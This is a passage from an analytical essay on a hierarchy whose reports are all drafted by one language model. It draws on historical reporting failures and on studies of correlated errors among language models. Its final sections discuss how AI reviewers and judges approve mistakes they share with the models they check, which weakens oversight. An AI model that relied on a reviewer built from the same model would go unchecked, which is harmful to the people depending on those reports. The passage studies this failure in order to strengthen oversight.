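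Still, people don't always play things down. *Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) combined field data with experiments and found that hierarchy can push managers to pass information up as well as to withhold it. When no boss is involved, people may even exaggerate danger. *The Amplification of Risk in Experimental Diffusion Chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) had chains of ten people pass along information about triclosan, a chemical used in soaps and toothpaste. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and they increasingly differed from one chain to another. Participants also reshaped the message to fit what they already believed, so those who were worried made the next person more worried.

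The direction of a human reporter's bias therefore seems to depend on the reporter's interests and prior beliefs. People in a single chain of command often share interests, because a defect at the plant embarrasses the plant manager, the division head and the vice president alike. Interests are more likely to conflict between departments. At the pump company, the four managers above the engineer would probably cancel little of the bias in the reports, and a quality director whose budget depends on finding defects would probably cancel more.

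### What people lose when they summarize summaries

Condensing a text also loses facts, whatever the writer's motives. Ribeiro, Gligorić and West measured this loss in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), using online workers who had no boss to please. They started with 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long. One worker cut an abstract to 1,000 characters, another cut that summary to 500, and others continued to 250, 125 and 64. Each abstract went through eight of these chains. For comparison, other workers condensed the original abstract directly to each of the five lengths.

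This comparison separates the loss caused by shortening from the loss caused by relaying. Any 64-character summary must leave out nearly everything. But if a summary made from earlier summaries is worse than an equally short one made from the original, the extra loss comes from relaying.

The researchers broke each abstract into facts about the participants, the treatment or exposure, the outcomes and the conclusion. Raters then judged whether each summary kept a fact in full, kept its essence, lost it or contradicted it. Accuracy fell most for conclusions, which the chains represented correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length did. At 64 characters, conclusions made up 4% of the facts kept in full in the chains and 13% of those in the direct summaries. Details about participants made up 29% and 14%, respectively.

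One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but that the association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. In one chain of summaries, this qualification became harder to follow at each step, and the last summary contradicted the original finding. Similarly, the pump company's engineer concludes in her note that shipments should stop, but a reader two layers up may know how many housings the plant inspected without knowing what she wanted done about them.

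Ribeiro and colleagues also found that summaries written from the best summary at the previous step kept most kinds of facts at least as well as direct summaries did, though they still did worse on the main conclusion. A clear intermediate version can be easier to condense than a page of jargon. Summaries that reused the original's key terms also lost less meaning in later steps than summaries of similar quality that paraphrased them, which is a reason for the plant manager to keep the word "burst".

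Among workers who read the original abstract, those who scored well on a quiz about the topic lost fewer facts than those who scored badly, but the difference in facts lost was not significant among workers who read someone else's summary. A chief operating officer who understands valve housings may therefore have little chance to use that knowledge if the paragraph he receives mentions only a supplier quality issue.

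The workers were unfamiliar with the subject, the texts were medical, and nobody had a reason to mislead, so these effects may differ in size in company reports. But people working separately still tended to lose the same kind of fact, so some of the uniformity people fear from a shared drafter may come from summarizing itself.

### People who tell the truth at a cost

Even if most human reporters are biased in the same direction, a mixed hierarchy could benefit from a few unusually honest people. The best evidence that such people exist comes from experiments in which participants can lie for money without being caught. Typically, each participant rolls a die in private, reports the result, and is paid more for higher numbers. The experimenter can't tell whether any one person lied but can compare the group's reports with what fair dice would produce.

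*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 such studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and raising the stakes made little difference. The researchers concluded that people behave this way because they care both about being honest and about appearing honest.

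Individuals vary widely around this average. In an earlier experiment, *Lies in Disguise* (2013), Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated that 39% of participants were fully honest and about 20% lied as much as they could. Others lied partially, claiming a good roll but not the best one. An organization that staffs its layers with different people is likely to include some from each group. But almost all the lying goes in the direction that pays, so these experiments give much more reason to hope that somebody will speak up than that errors will cancel. They also leave out much of what keeps employees quiet, because reporting a die roll honestly costs a little money but doesn't accuse a colleague or annoy a boss.

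In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. Journalists and industry regulators also exposed substantial shares. In 82% of cases in which the employee whistleblower's name was known, the employee lost their job, quit under duress or ended up with significantly different duties.

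Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that many employees elsewhere know about fraud and decide that reporting it would do them more harm than good.

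These cases include only frauds that somebody discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, estimates how many go undiscovered by using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which brought extra scrutiny to its former clients. It concludes that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. A fraud at a large company often has several witnesses, so the number that stay hidden suggests that few witnesses are willing to speak, or that the same fears keep them all quiet. The earlier calculation with 20 independent reporters therefore probably overestimates how likely real employees are to report a fraud.

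### Sam Adams and the count of enemy forces

An honest report also has to change something once it arrives. Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst, began studying the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, in 1965. He noticed that the official count of their forces hardly moved, even though reported casualties and desertions were high enough that it should have been falling fast. In August 1966 he read a captured document that put the number of local guerrillas and militia in Binh Dinh province at about 50,000, while the US military command in Saigon listed 4,500. As he recalled in a magazine article, *Vietnam Cover-Up* (1975), he found similar gaps in other documents and came to believe that the enemy had close to 600,000 people, roughly twice the official total.

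His superiors circulated his first paper only narrowly, as a draft, but by 1967 much of the CIA agreed that the official count was too low, and the agency argued for a higher one in a series of meetings with the military. Some officers in Saigon also had doubts about the count. Harold Ford's history for the CIA, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* (1998), recounts that the command's intelligence chief, General Joseph McChristian, brought higher figures to his commander, General William Westmoreland, in the spring of 1967. Colonel Gains Hawkins, who ran the military's count, later said that he had defended numbers he thought were too low.

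The command objected mainly to counting the part-time village militia. This was a serious objection, because many of the militia had no weapons and they included women, old men and teenagers. But the command also worried about publicity. In August 1967 General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, warned in a cable that including the militia would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, when the press had been given a figure of about 299,000. He feared that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion after the command had projected success for months.

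In September the CIA conceded to the military. The joint estimate that followed in November put enemy military strength at 223,000 to 248,000, listed political organizers separately and gave no number for the militia. The CIA and the military had started as parallel channels with different information, but after they negotiated a single estimate, the president received the military's answer as the view of both institutions.

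Adams left the CIA director's Vietnam staff at the end of January 1968, just as the communists launched the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam. After Tet the CIA argued for much higher totals again, and the military still refused to accept them. Adams asked for an internal investigation of how the agency had handled the numbers, without much result. He copied documents, buried some of them on land near his home, and resigned in 1973. A congressional committee largely supported his account in 1975. In 1982 CBS broadcast a documentary based on his work. Westmoreland sued for $120 million but dropped the suit in 1985 without receiving any money.

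Adams noticed what others missed and persisted when colleagues compromised, and the worry about a shared drafter is that organizations would lose these qualities. Yet his persistence changed little while the estimate was still open, and most of its effect came years later through outsiders. Tet, rather than his memos, seems to have reopened the question. Leaders in ordinary workplaces can also be hard to persuade. A laboratory experiment by the management scholar Ethan Burris, described in Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013), found that leaders often react badly when someone suggests that their favored plan has problems.

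Intelligence agencies have since tried to protect people like Adams. Zulauf, in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, calls objectivity a core ethic of the profession and quotes a promise by Avril Haines, a US director of national intelligence, not to retaliate against analysts who tell her what she doesn't want to hear. Such a promise might have made Adams's years at the agency easier. But he stayed for more than five years after the 1967 estimate. What he lacked that autumn was a way to get his number to the president without the military's consent.

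## Past cases of one filter shared by a whole system

Some institutions have pushed all their reporters in the same direction, and engineers have built safety systems out of exact copies. These cases count against the claim that a shared drafter has no close precedent. That claim relies on cases like that of Sam Adams and the officers in Saigon, who worked for one government and still arrived at different counts.

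Four questions help compare these cases with a same-model hierarchy. Was the shared element present at every layer? Did it determine what people noticed and wrote, or only what they dared to say? Could an individual depart from it? Could an outsider have measured its effect before it did damage?

### Officials who all gained by exaggerating

In 1958 China's leaders launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to multiply farm and industrial output within a few years. They merged villages into huge communes and demanded record harvests. Communes reported their grain harvests to counties, counties to provinces, and provinces to Beijing. At each level, officials won praise for claiming record harvests and risked being accused of disloyalty for reporting ordinary ones.

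China's government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes. It lowered the figure to 250 million the next year, and later official statistics put it at about 200 million. Nobody knows how much each level of officials added, and some of the pressure came from targets set at the top. But four levels that each added 17% would be enough to turn 200 million into 375 million. The state then took grain from villages based on the inflated figures, which helped cause a famine that killed between 15 million and 45 million people, by most estimates.

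The incentive to exaggerate shaped what officials wrote at every level, but they still had their own knowledge of the facts. A county secretary who doubled his harvest on paper could still look into the granary. The pressure also varied among officials. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), Kung and Chen found that provinces took more excess grain when their leaders were alternate members of the party's Central Committee, who could still be promoted to full membership.

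Officials could also depart from the pattern, but they risked punishment. In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticized the campaign in a private letter to Mao Zedong. Mao circulated the letter, dismissed him and began a new purge, and other officials learned to keep quiet. Outsiders with access to the granaries could have measured the exaggeration by weighing the grain. But the statistical offices answered to local party committees, and villagers sometimes moved rice from several fields into one before an important visitor arrived.

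When Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state, spent several weeks in the villages of his home province in 1961, people told him about the hunger. They still knew the truth and shared it when someone powerful came to ask. The pump company's engineer would have the same kind of firsthand knowledge even if a model drafted every report above her. But a division head in the middle layers who has read only a model's draft may not know what it left out, whereas a Chinese county secretary knew what he was hiding.

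### Estimates built on earlier estimates

According to the official account, fear played a much smaller part in American intelligence agencies' misjudgment of Iraq. In October 2002 the agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear program. According to the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgments. The Commission found no indication that they had distorted the evidence, and the analysts believed what they reported.

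One of the causes the Commission identified was "layering", in which analysts built a new judgment on an earlier one without carrying forward the doubts attached to it. For example, the estimate that Iraq held 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons rested mainly on gaps in Iraq's own accounts and on its capacity to produce the weapons. The agencies admitted they had little specific information about the stockpile, but did not make clear how much of the figure was an assumption.

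The analysts then added that Iraq had produced much of the stockpile in the past year. They based this on satellite pictures of activity at ammunition depots, which they took for movements of chemical weapons. The activity was probably ordinary maintenance and logistics. Part of the apparent increase may have arisen because the agencies had more than doubled their satellite photography of Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and the analysts didn't know how large that increase was.

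Doubts left out of reports add up quickly. If each of three judgments has an 80% chance of being right provided the one before it is right, all three are right only 51% of the time. A reader who sees only the final judgment and its 80% will be far too confident.

The assumption that Iraq still had weapons was so strong that analysts treated contrary evidence as a sign of deception. When satellite pictures from 2001 contradicted an informant known as Curveball, who had described mobile biological weapons plants, analysts attributed the mismatch to concealment. The Iraq case is closer to a shared AI drafter than the China case is, because the belief affected what people noticed as well as what they wrote.

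However, the State Department's intelligence bureau, the Energy Department and the Air Force all recorded dissents in the 2002 estimate, and the WMD Commission judged these at least somewhat closer to the truth than the majority view. The Energy Department had its own centrifuge experts, who doubted that the aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were meant for enriching uranium. The president's daily briefings overstated the case by using striking headlines and repeating the same questionable data.

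Before the war, someone with full access could have traced each claim back to its source, as the Commission did afterwards with hundreds of interviews and thousands of documents. But there was no way to have the analysts repeat their work on invented countries to measure how often they assumed the worst.

Replacing the analysts would not have fully solved the problem either, because several of them relied on the same thin evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proves a version of this for AI reviewers, whose approvals can all depend on one faulty source no matter how many reviewers there are.

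### A format that flattened the warning

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, a team of engineers assessed the damage and presented its findings on PowerPoint slides. *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

The board that investigated the accident reproduced one slide in its chapter on the organizational causes. The slide's title suggested that test data gave reason for confidence in the tiles that protected the wing. In small type on the last line, the engineers noted that the foam had a volume of 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The tests therefore gave very little evidence about a piece 640 times as large, but readers had to work this out themselves from a crowded slide.

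*The Accident's Organizational Causes* (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003) describes how explanations and supporting information drop out as reports pass from analysts to middle managers and then to senior leaders. After reviewing one slide, the board thought a senior manager could easily read it without realizing that lives were at risk. The board was also surprised to receive similar slides from NASA officials instead of technical reports, so the format was common across the agency.

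Even so, slides were not used at every level. The manager who heard the engineers' presentation summarized it aloud for the mission's senior managers later that morning, and conveyed even less of the engineers' doubt. Engineers could also write to one another without using slides. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who wanted pictures of the wing, drafted an email calling the refusal to seek them wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to bypass the chain of command.

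Rocha had noticed the danger and described it plainly, but his rank stopped him, and a longer written report might not have changed that. It is therefore hard to say how much of the failure was due to the slides. NASA could have tested their effect with little effort by giving the same findings to one group of managers as slides and to another as prose, then asking each group what it thought the danger was.

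How closely a language model compares to a slide template depends on how managers use the model. A template limits space and encourages fragments, but the Columbia engineers still chose their own titles. A manager who accepts a model's draft of a slide gives up that decision, because the model writes the title too.

### A backup that failed first

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. The European rocket Ariane 5 provided a clear example on its first flight on June 4, 1996, when it veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began.

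The Ariane 5 rocket on Flight 501 carried two units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and the other running alongside it as a backup. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the units had identical hardware and software, and nearly all of the software came from Ariane 4.

One part of this software kept running after lift-off, when it no longer served a purpose. It calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded the limit and the backup unit stopped working. About a twentieth of a second later, the active unit stopped for the same reason and sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles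 to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Both units were physically sound. The designers had prepared for random hardware faults, and an identical spare is a good defence against those because two working components rarely fail at the same time. It gives no protection against a design error, because the spare has the same error. The pump company would make the same mistake if it used a second copy of its model to check the first copy's draft for omissions caused by their shared training.

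Both units could only follow their program. The people around them could have acted differently, but they all made the same error. They had found seven variables that might overflow and protected only four, partly to limit the load on the computer. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to this decision, and reviews that included outside experts missed the problem. Having different employers and training didn't help, because everyone accepted the same reasoning about what the old software could handle.

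The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault, and simulations after the accident reproduced it. Engineers had left the real units out of the full flight simulations, in part because they considered them already qualified. But the units' long record of success on Ariane 4 did not show that they would work on Ariane 5's different flight path. A firm that tests its model only on routine quarterly reports takes a similar risk, because those tests don't show how the model will report a defect such as a cracked housing.

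Copies of a language model vary more than this, so two of them will seldom fail in the same way a twentieth of a second apart.

### Twenty-seven programs by different people

The obvious alternative to running identical software is N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system follows the majority of the outputs. Such a system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

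In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, write the same program. It read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

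The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

However, the failures clustered. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened about 127 times. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. A statistical test rejected independence (z = 100.51, against a threshold of 2.33).

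Programs from the two universities shared many failures, so a common background doesn't explain the overlap well. The students had made similar mistakes in reasoning. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem they had found hardest.

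This result weakens the case for a mixed hierarchy, but the published counts also partly support it. The average program failed on about 702 of the million inputs, and a vote among three copies of one program would have been no improvement. A vote among three programs picked at random would have gone wrong on about 37, counting every input on which at least two of the three failed. Using programs by different authors would therefore have cut failures nineteenfold, though this is much less than the reduction expected from independent programs, which would have gone wrong on about 1.

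Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result, which came from short programs written by students, might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot establish independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. N-version programming is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

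### Why different people fail on the same cases

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how people who never communicate can fail together. Imagine everyone who might write a given program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose programs would fail on input x. A difficult input has a high θ. If two programmers are chosen at random, the probability that both of their programs fail on a random input is

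E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would be (E[θ])². The actual probability has the variance of θ added to it, which measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the inputs. Failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

The same reasoning applies to reports. Suppose nine in ten warnings at the pump company are easy, and everyone passes them on. The rest are hard, perhaps because hairline cracks look harmless to anyone who hasn't seen a housing burst. Each reporter misses half of the hard warnings, or 5% of all warnings. If their misses were independent, two reporters would both miss 0.25% of warnings. Because they find the same warnings hard, they both miss 2.5%, ten times as many. Their error correlation ρ is about 0.47, although neither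 has influenced the other.

If two copies of a model always treated a given warning alike, adding the second copy would leave the loss at 5%, while adding a second human reporter halves it. The halving depends on the invented rates, but a second person drawn from the same population can never do worse than a perfect copy in this calculation, because θ² is never larger than θ.

Adding voters also makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong on cases that most people get wrong, such as an input on which 60% of programmers fail. Eckhardt and Lee's main example had no such inputs, but it still needed 17 program versions to reach a failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the versions had failed independently. They had to invent the spread of difficulty in that example because nobody had yet measured it.

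*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory from random variety among programmers to versions written by deliberately different methods, where an input that is hard under one method may be easy under another. It showed that such versions fail together less often, and in theory even less often than independent ones. The pump company could have one channel inspect housings and another count customers' complaints, since a crack too fine for an inspector to see may still cause a leak that a customer reports. Simply hiring another plant manager or buying another vendor's model offers no such assurance, since different language models also share many errors.

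### What one drafter would add

| Case | What was shared | At every layer? | Did it decide what people noticed and wrote? | Could individuals depart? | Could outsiders measure it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's grain reports | Incentive | Yes | What they wrote | Yes, at great risk | Yes, with access to the grain |
| Iraq estimates | Assumption | Most, but not all, agencies | Largely both | Yes, and some did | Only by tracing each claim |
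| *Columbia* slides | Format | No, some reports were oral | Partly what they wrote | Yes, outside the slides | Yes |
| Ariane 5 units | Exact software | No layers, two parallel units | It fixed the units' output | No | Yes |
| 27 programs | The problem's difficulty | No layers, separate authors | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Same-model hierarchy | Drafter's dispositions | Yes | The draft, and what later layers can see | People can, copies perhaps not | Yes, for known kinds of warning |

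Much of the worry about a shared drafter is old. China's officials differed in temperament and private knowledge, but a common incentive still pushed their reports in one direction at every level. Engineers knew about common-cause failure long before Ariane 5. Large institutions have repeatedly failed to keep employees as independent as Reid and colleagues' comparison assumes.

None of these five cases had one drafter with identical dispositions writing reports at every level. China's Great Leap Forward comes closest in how much of the system the filter covered. Ariane 5 comes closest in how alike the reporters were, but its two units worked side by side, and neither had to summarize an incomplete report from the other. The cases were picked because they involved a shared filter, not through a survey of history, so a closer precedent may exist. Even if the arrangement is new, that doesn't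 make it more dangerous. The Great Leap Forward did far more harm than the other cases, even though its reporters were linked much more loosely than AI drafters with shared weights.

How far a real company would go beyond these precedents depends on how much its managers change the model's drafts before signing them. If they rewrite the drafts from their own knowledge, the model is a more intrusive version of NASA's slide template. There may be no division head who privately knows what the report left out if managers only sign.

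The model has one advantage over the county secretaries and the Iraq analysts, because a company can test it on invented warnings before using it. Ariane's engineers could have run a comparable test but decided it was unnecessary.

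## Measurements of how often language models make the same errors

When many language models answer the same questions, they tend to miss the same ones and often choose the same wrong answer. Copies of one model share the most errors, but models from different companies also share far more than chance would predict. Using different models at different levels of an organization therefore seems to remove only part of the shared error. Nearly all of this evidence comes from test answers and ratings, and very little concerns facts that a report leaves out.

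### Two ways to count a shared error

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about four questions. If both are wrong on ten, their error correlation ρ is 0.375. Liu and colleagues estimate ρ by scoring each answer +1 if right and −1 if wrong, then averaging the correlation over pairs of agents and over tasks.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both miss. They left out questions that either model got right, because two good models agree on many answers simply by being right.

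A high score on this measure doesn't imply a high ρ. If the two models in the example have only four missed questions in common and choose the same wrong answer on each, they agree on 100% of their joint errors, but ρ is 0. If the question is whether cracked housings justify stopping shipments, there is only one wrong answer, so only ρ is informative.

### Agreement on wrong answers across hundreds of models

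Kim and colleagues used data from two public leaderboards, which rank models by test scores, to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Stanford's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four choices each. The average pair agreed on 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten choices. Average agreement was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random picking.

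These comparisons probably overstate how much the models have in common because their baseline is random picking, which would make all wrong answers equally likely. Test writers try to include some wrong answers that look right, and two people who had never met could choose the same one.

Two models agreed on errors more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. Some close matches had no visible explanation. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. The pump company could therefore buy models from two vendors and effectively get the same model twice.

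More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. In the Helm regression, agreement is about 13.5 percentage points higher when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 2.2 points higher when they come from the same company. On the Hugging Face data, the increases are about 5 points for accuracy and 6.6 for a shared company. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging even when they look different on the surface. Another possible explanation is that more accurate models miss mainly the hard questions, where nearly all models choose the same wrong answer.

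### Newer models and stricter tests

The models that Kim and colleagues discuss by name include Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which date from 2024. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. They also used a stricter definition of chance. For each pair of models, they checked how often the wrong answers of the other 36 models coincided on each question. If the two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the others' wrong answers match with average probability h, then the pair should give the same wrong answer in

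h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

of the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. With error rates of 20% and h = 0.5, this comes to 5.6%.

Tieman and Markou put the excess over this figure on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the highest possible agreement. The excess averaged 0.167 among the pairs of models that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike. In the 20% example, models with these values would give the same wrong answer in 21% and 14% of cases, instead of 5.6%. Tempting wrong answers therefore don't account for all of the overlap. Hard questions might account for much of the rest, because the formula assumes that each model's errors fall evenly across the questions.

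A manager's review of a draft is more like grading than taking a test. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three recent language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, as graders of essays, dialogues and other texts. They also tested Jev, a program that picks from a fixed list of ratings and writes no text. They selected 84 ratings that Jev got wrong with high confidence. The language models repeated 96% of these errors, compared with about 50% expected from their ratings of comparable items. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95%.

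In this experiment, an error is a rating that differs from the human raters' average. There were several raters for 72 of the confident errors, and they disagreed with each other on 62 of those, so some of the shared errors are matters of opinion.

Jev and all three language models also gave lower ratings on average than the human raters in six of the seven collections of texts with graded ratings. On the essays, 36% of the human ratings were in the top two levels, compared with no more than about 4% for any of these graders. So a bias that models share needn't favor good news. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest several possible causes, including habits learned from similar training data and rating conventions that only the humans knew, but their data can't distinguish between them.

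### Two copies on the same task

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) made the most direct measurement on copies of the same model. They gave pairs of agents retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, checking a transaction limit or including a mandatory disclaimer. Ordinary code, rather than another model, checked whether each agent had met its requirements. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another, and both had to succeed. The first agent always ran on the same small Mistral model. The second ran on a copy of that model, a weaker Mistral model or a Google model, with 6,000 tasks for each pairing.

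With two copies, the first agent failed on 39% of tasks and the second on 37%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, matters most to someone who wants a second agent to make up for the first one's failures.

| Second agent | Tasks on which both failed | Joint failures as a share of tasks on which either failed | Second agent succeeded when the first failed |
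|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first | 36.3% | 90.0% | 8.0% |
| Weaker model, same company | 38.2% | 73.6% | 2.8% |
| Model from another company | 33.1% | 79.4% | 12.7% |

The weaker model has the lowest overlap in the middle column mainly because it failed on many tasks that the first agent handled correctly. When the first agent failed, the weaker model succeeded less often than a copy of the first agent did. A second agent can therefore look more independent on a measure of overlap because it is worse at the tasks.

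Some of the joint failures arose because the second agent received faulty work. In a smaller run with Grok 4.5 first and the original Mistral model second, the Mistral model failed on only 6% of tasks. The comparison is rough because the runs used different random tasks, but it suggests that a good first draft may help a reporting chain more than a different model higher up.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested agents that worked in parallel without seeing each other's output. Even so, two copies of the same model both failed on about 83% of the tasks on which either failed. When a model from another company replaced one of the copies, the share fell to about 64%. Some of the remaining overlap probably comes from the difficulty of the tasks, which also made the 27 separately written programs fail together.

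This is good evidence that sharing a model increases joint failure, because the researchers deliberately changed the model and had fixed their main hypotheses in advance. They had also predicted that switching to another company's model would reduce joint failure more than switching to a different model from the same company, but the results did not consistently support this.

The effect may be larger or smaller in a company's reports. Bhardwaj and colleagues used a low-randomness setting, which makes copies behave more alike, and limited each answer to 160 tokens, roughly a paragraph. A stronger model writing at length might fail differently.

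### Different methods, same evidence

Bhardwaj and colleagues cite *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) as evidence of correlated failure in multi-agent systems. That study found joint errors at 3.53 times the rate expected under independence, but it didn't involve language models. One of its agents was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and another looked up the five most similar past cases. Both rated the severity of activity on a computer network, and a third component compared their ratings and decided which cases to send to a person.

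The two rating agents used different methods and shared no weights. They were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of 82,332 cases. Both were wrong on 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. McDonnell and colleagues attribute the high correlation to the agents' shared training data and their use of the same 30 measurements of each case.

The Iraq analysts who relied on the same weak evidence had a similar problem. The pump company would have it too if its production and quality departments both worked from the same blurred photographs of the housings.

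McDonnell and colleagues also show the risk of calling in a person only when two agents disagree. The two agents had agreed on 90.6% of the cases that the system rated as less severe than they were. The share is this high partly because the system had already settled disagreements by taking the more severe rating, which corrected most of the other mistakes. The published rates imply that the agents agreed on about 41% of these dangerous errors before that correction, so a check triggered only by disagreement would still have missed them.

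### What post-training adds

Models from different companies could also share errors because the companies train them in similar ways. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten models from ten providers, each before and after post-training. Each model repeatedly chose which of two applicants to invite to a job interview. The researchers varied the name and graduation year on one application to suggest a different race, sex or age.

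Post-training raised the correlation between two models' choices by an average of 0.377 when demographic differences were averaged out. It raised the correlation between their demographic biases by only 0.092.

Most of the agreement added by post-training was probably an improvement. Measures of how well the applicants' skills, past job titles and degrees fitted the job explained 9.3% of the variation in choices before post-training and 16.5% afterwards. Managers who get better at recognizing qualified applicants will agree more often, as will copies of a model that get better at recognizing serious defects. A high correlation between reports is therefore a concern only to the extent that the reports are wrong.

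The change in age bias is harder to defend. Eight of the ten models became less favorable to older applicants after post-training, and overall the post-trained models invited them 3.6% less often than the base models did. Bone and colleagues examined intermediate versions of one model and traced the change to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. That stage also improved the model's judgment of qualifications the most, so a developer can't simply leave it out.

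An applicant whom every employer rejects is much like a warning that every channel drops. At least nine of the ten models preferred the rival candidate in 5.6% of cases before post-training and 17.3% afterwards. Independent flips of a fair coin would have given about 1%. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had decided independently.

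Post-training might also lead models from different companies to describe bad news in the same way. The hiring study doesn't test this, but if it's true, the pump company's reports would still soften bad news in the same way after it changed vendors.

### Why a reviewer may approve a shared mistake

In a same-model hierarchy, the division head's copy reads a report that another copy drafted. Kim and colleagues tested a simple version of this review by having one model, the judge, mark other models' test answers against its own. When both models gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, and often overrated models from their own company by more.

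The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked a correct answer wrong whenever their own answer was mistaken. At the pump company, a copy used as a reviewer that wrongly classifies hairline cracks as harmless could remove the engineer's warning as an exaggeration, and so could do more harm than having no reviewer.

This method of marking is cruder than most real reviews. The judge never reads an argument for an answer, so nothing can change its verdict. If two copies of a model always gave the same answers, each would have to approve everything the other wrote. A reviewer that could see the engineer's photographs would be more likely to notice a mistake.

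Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models grading other models' answers favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. Their measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability each model gives to every option. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

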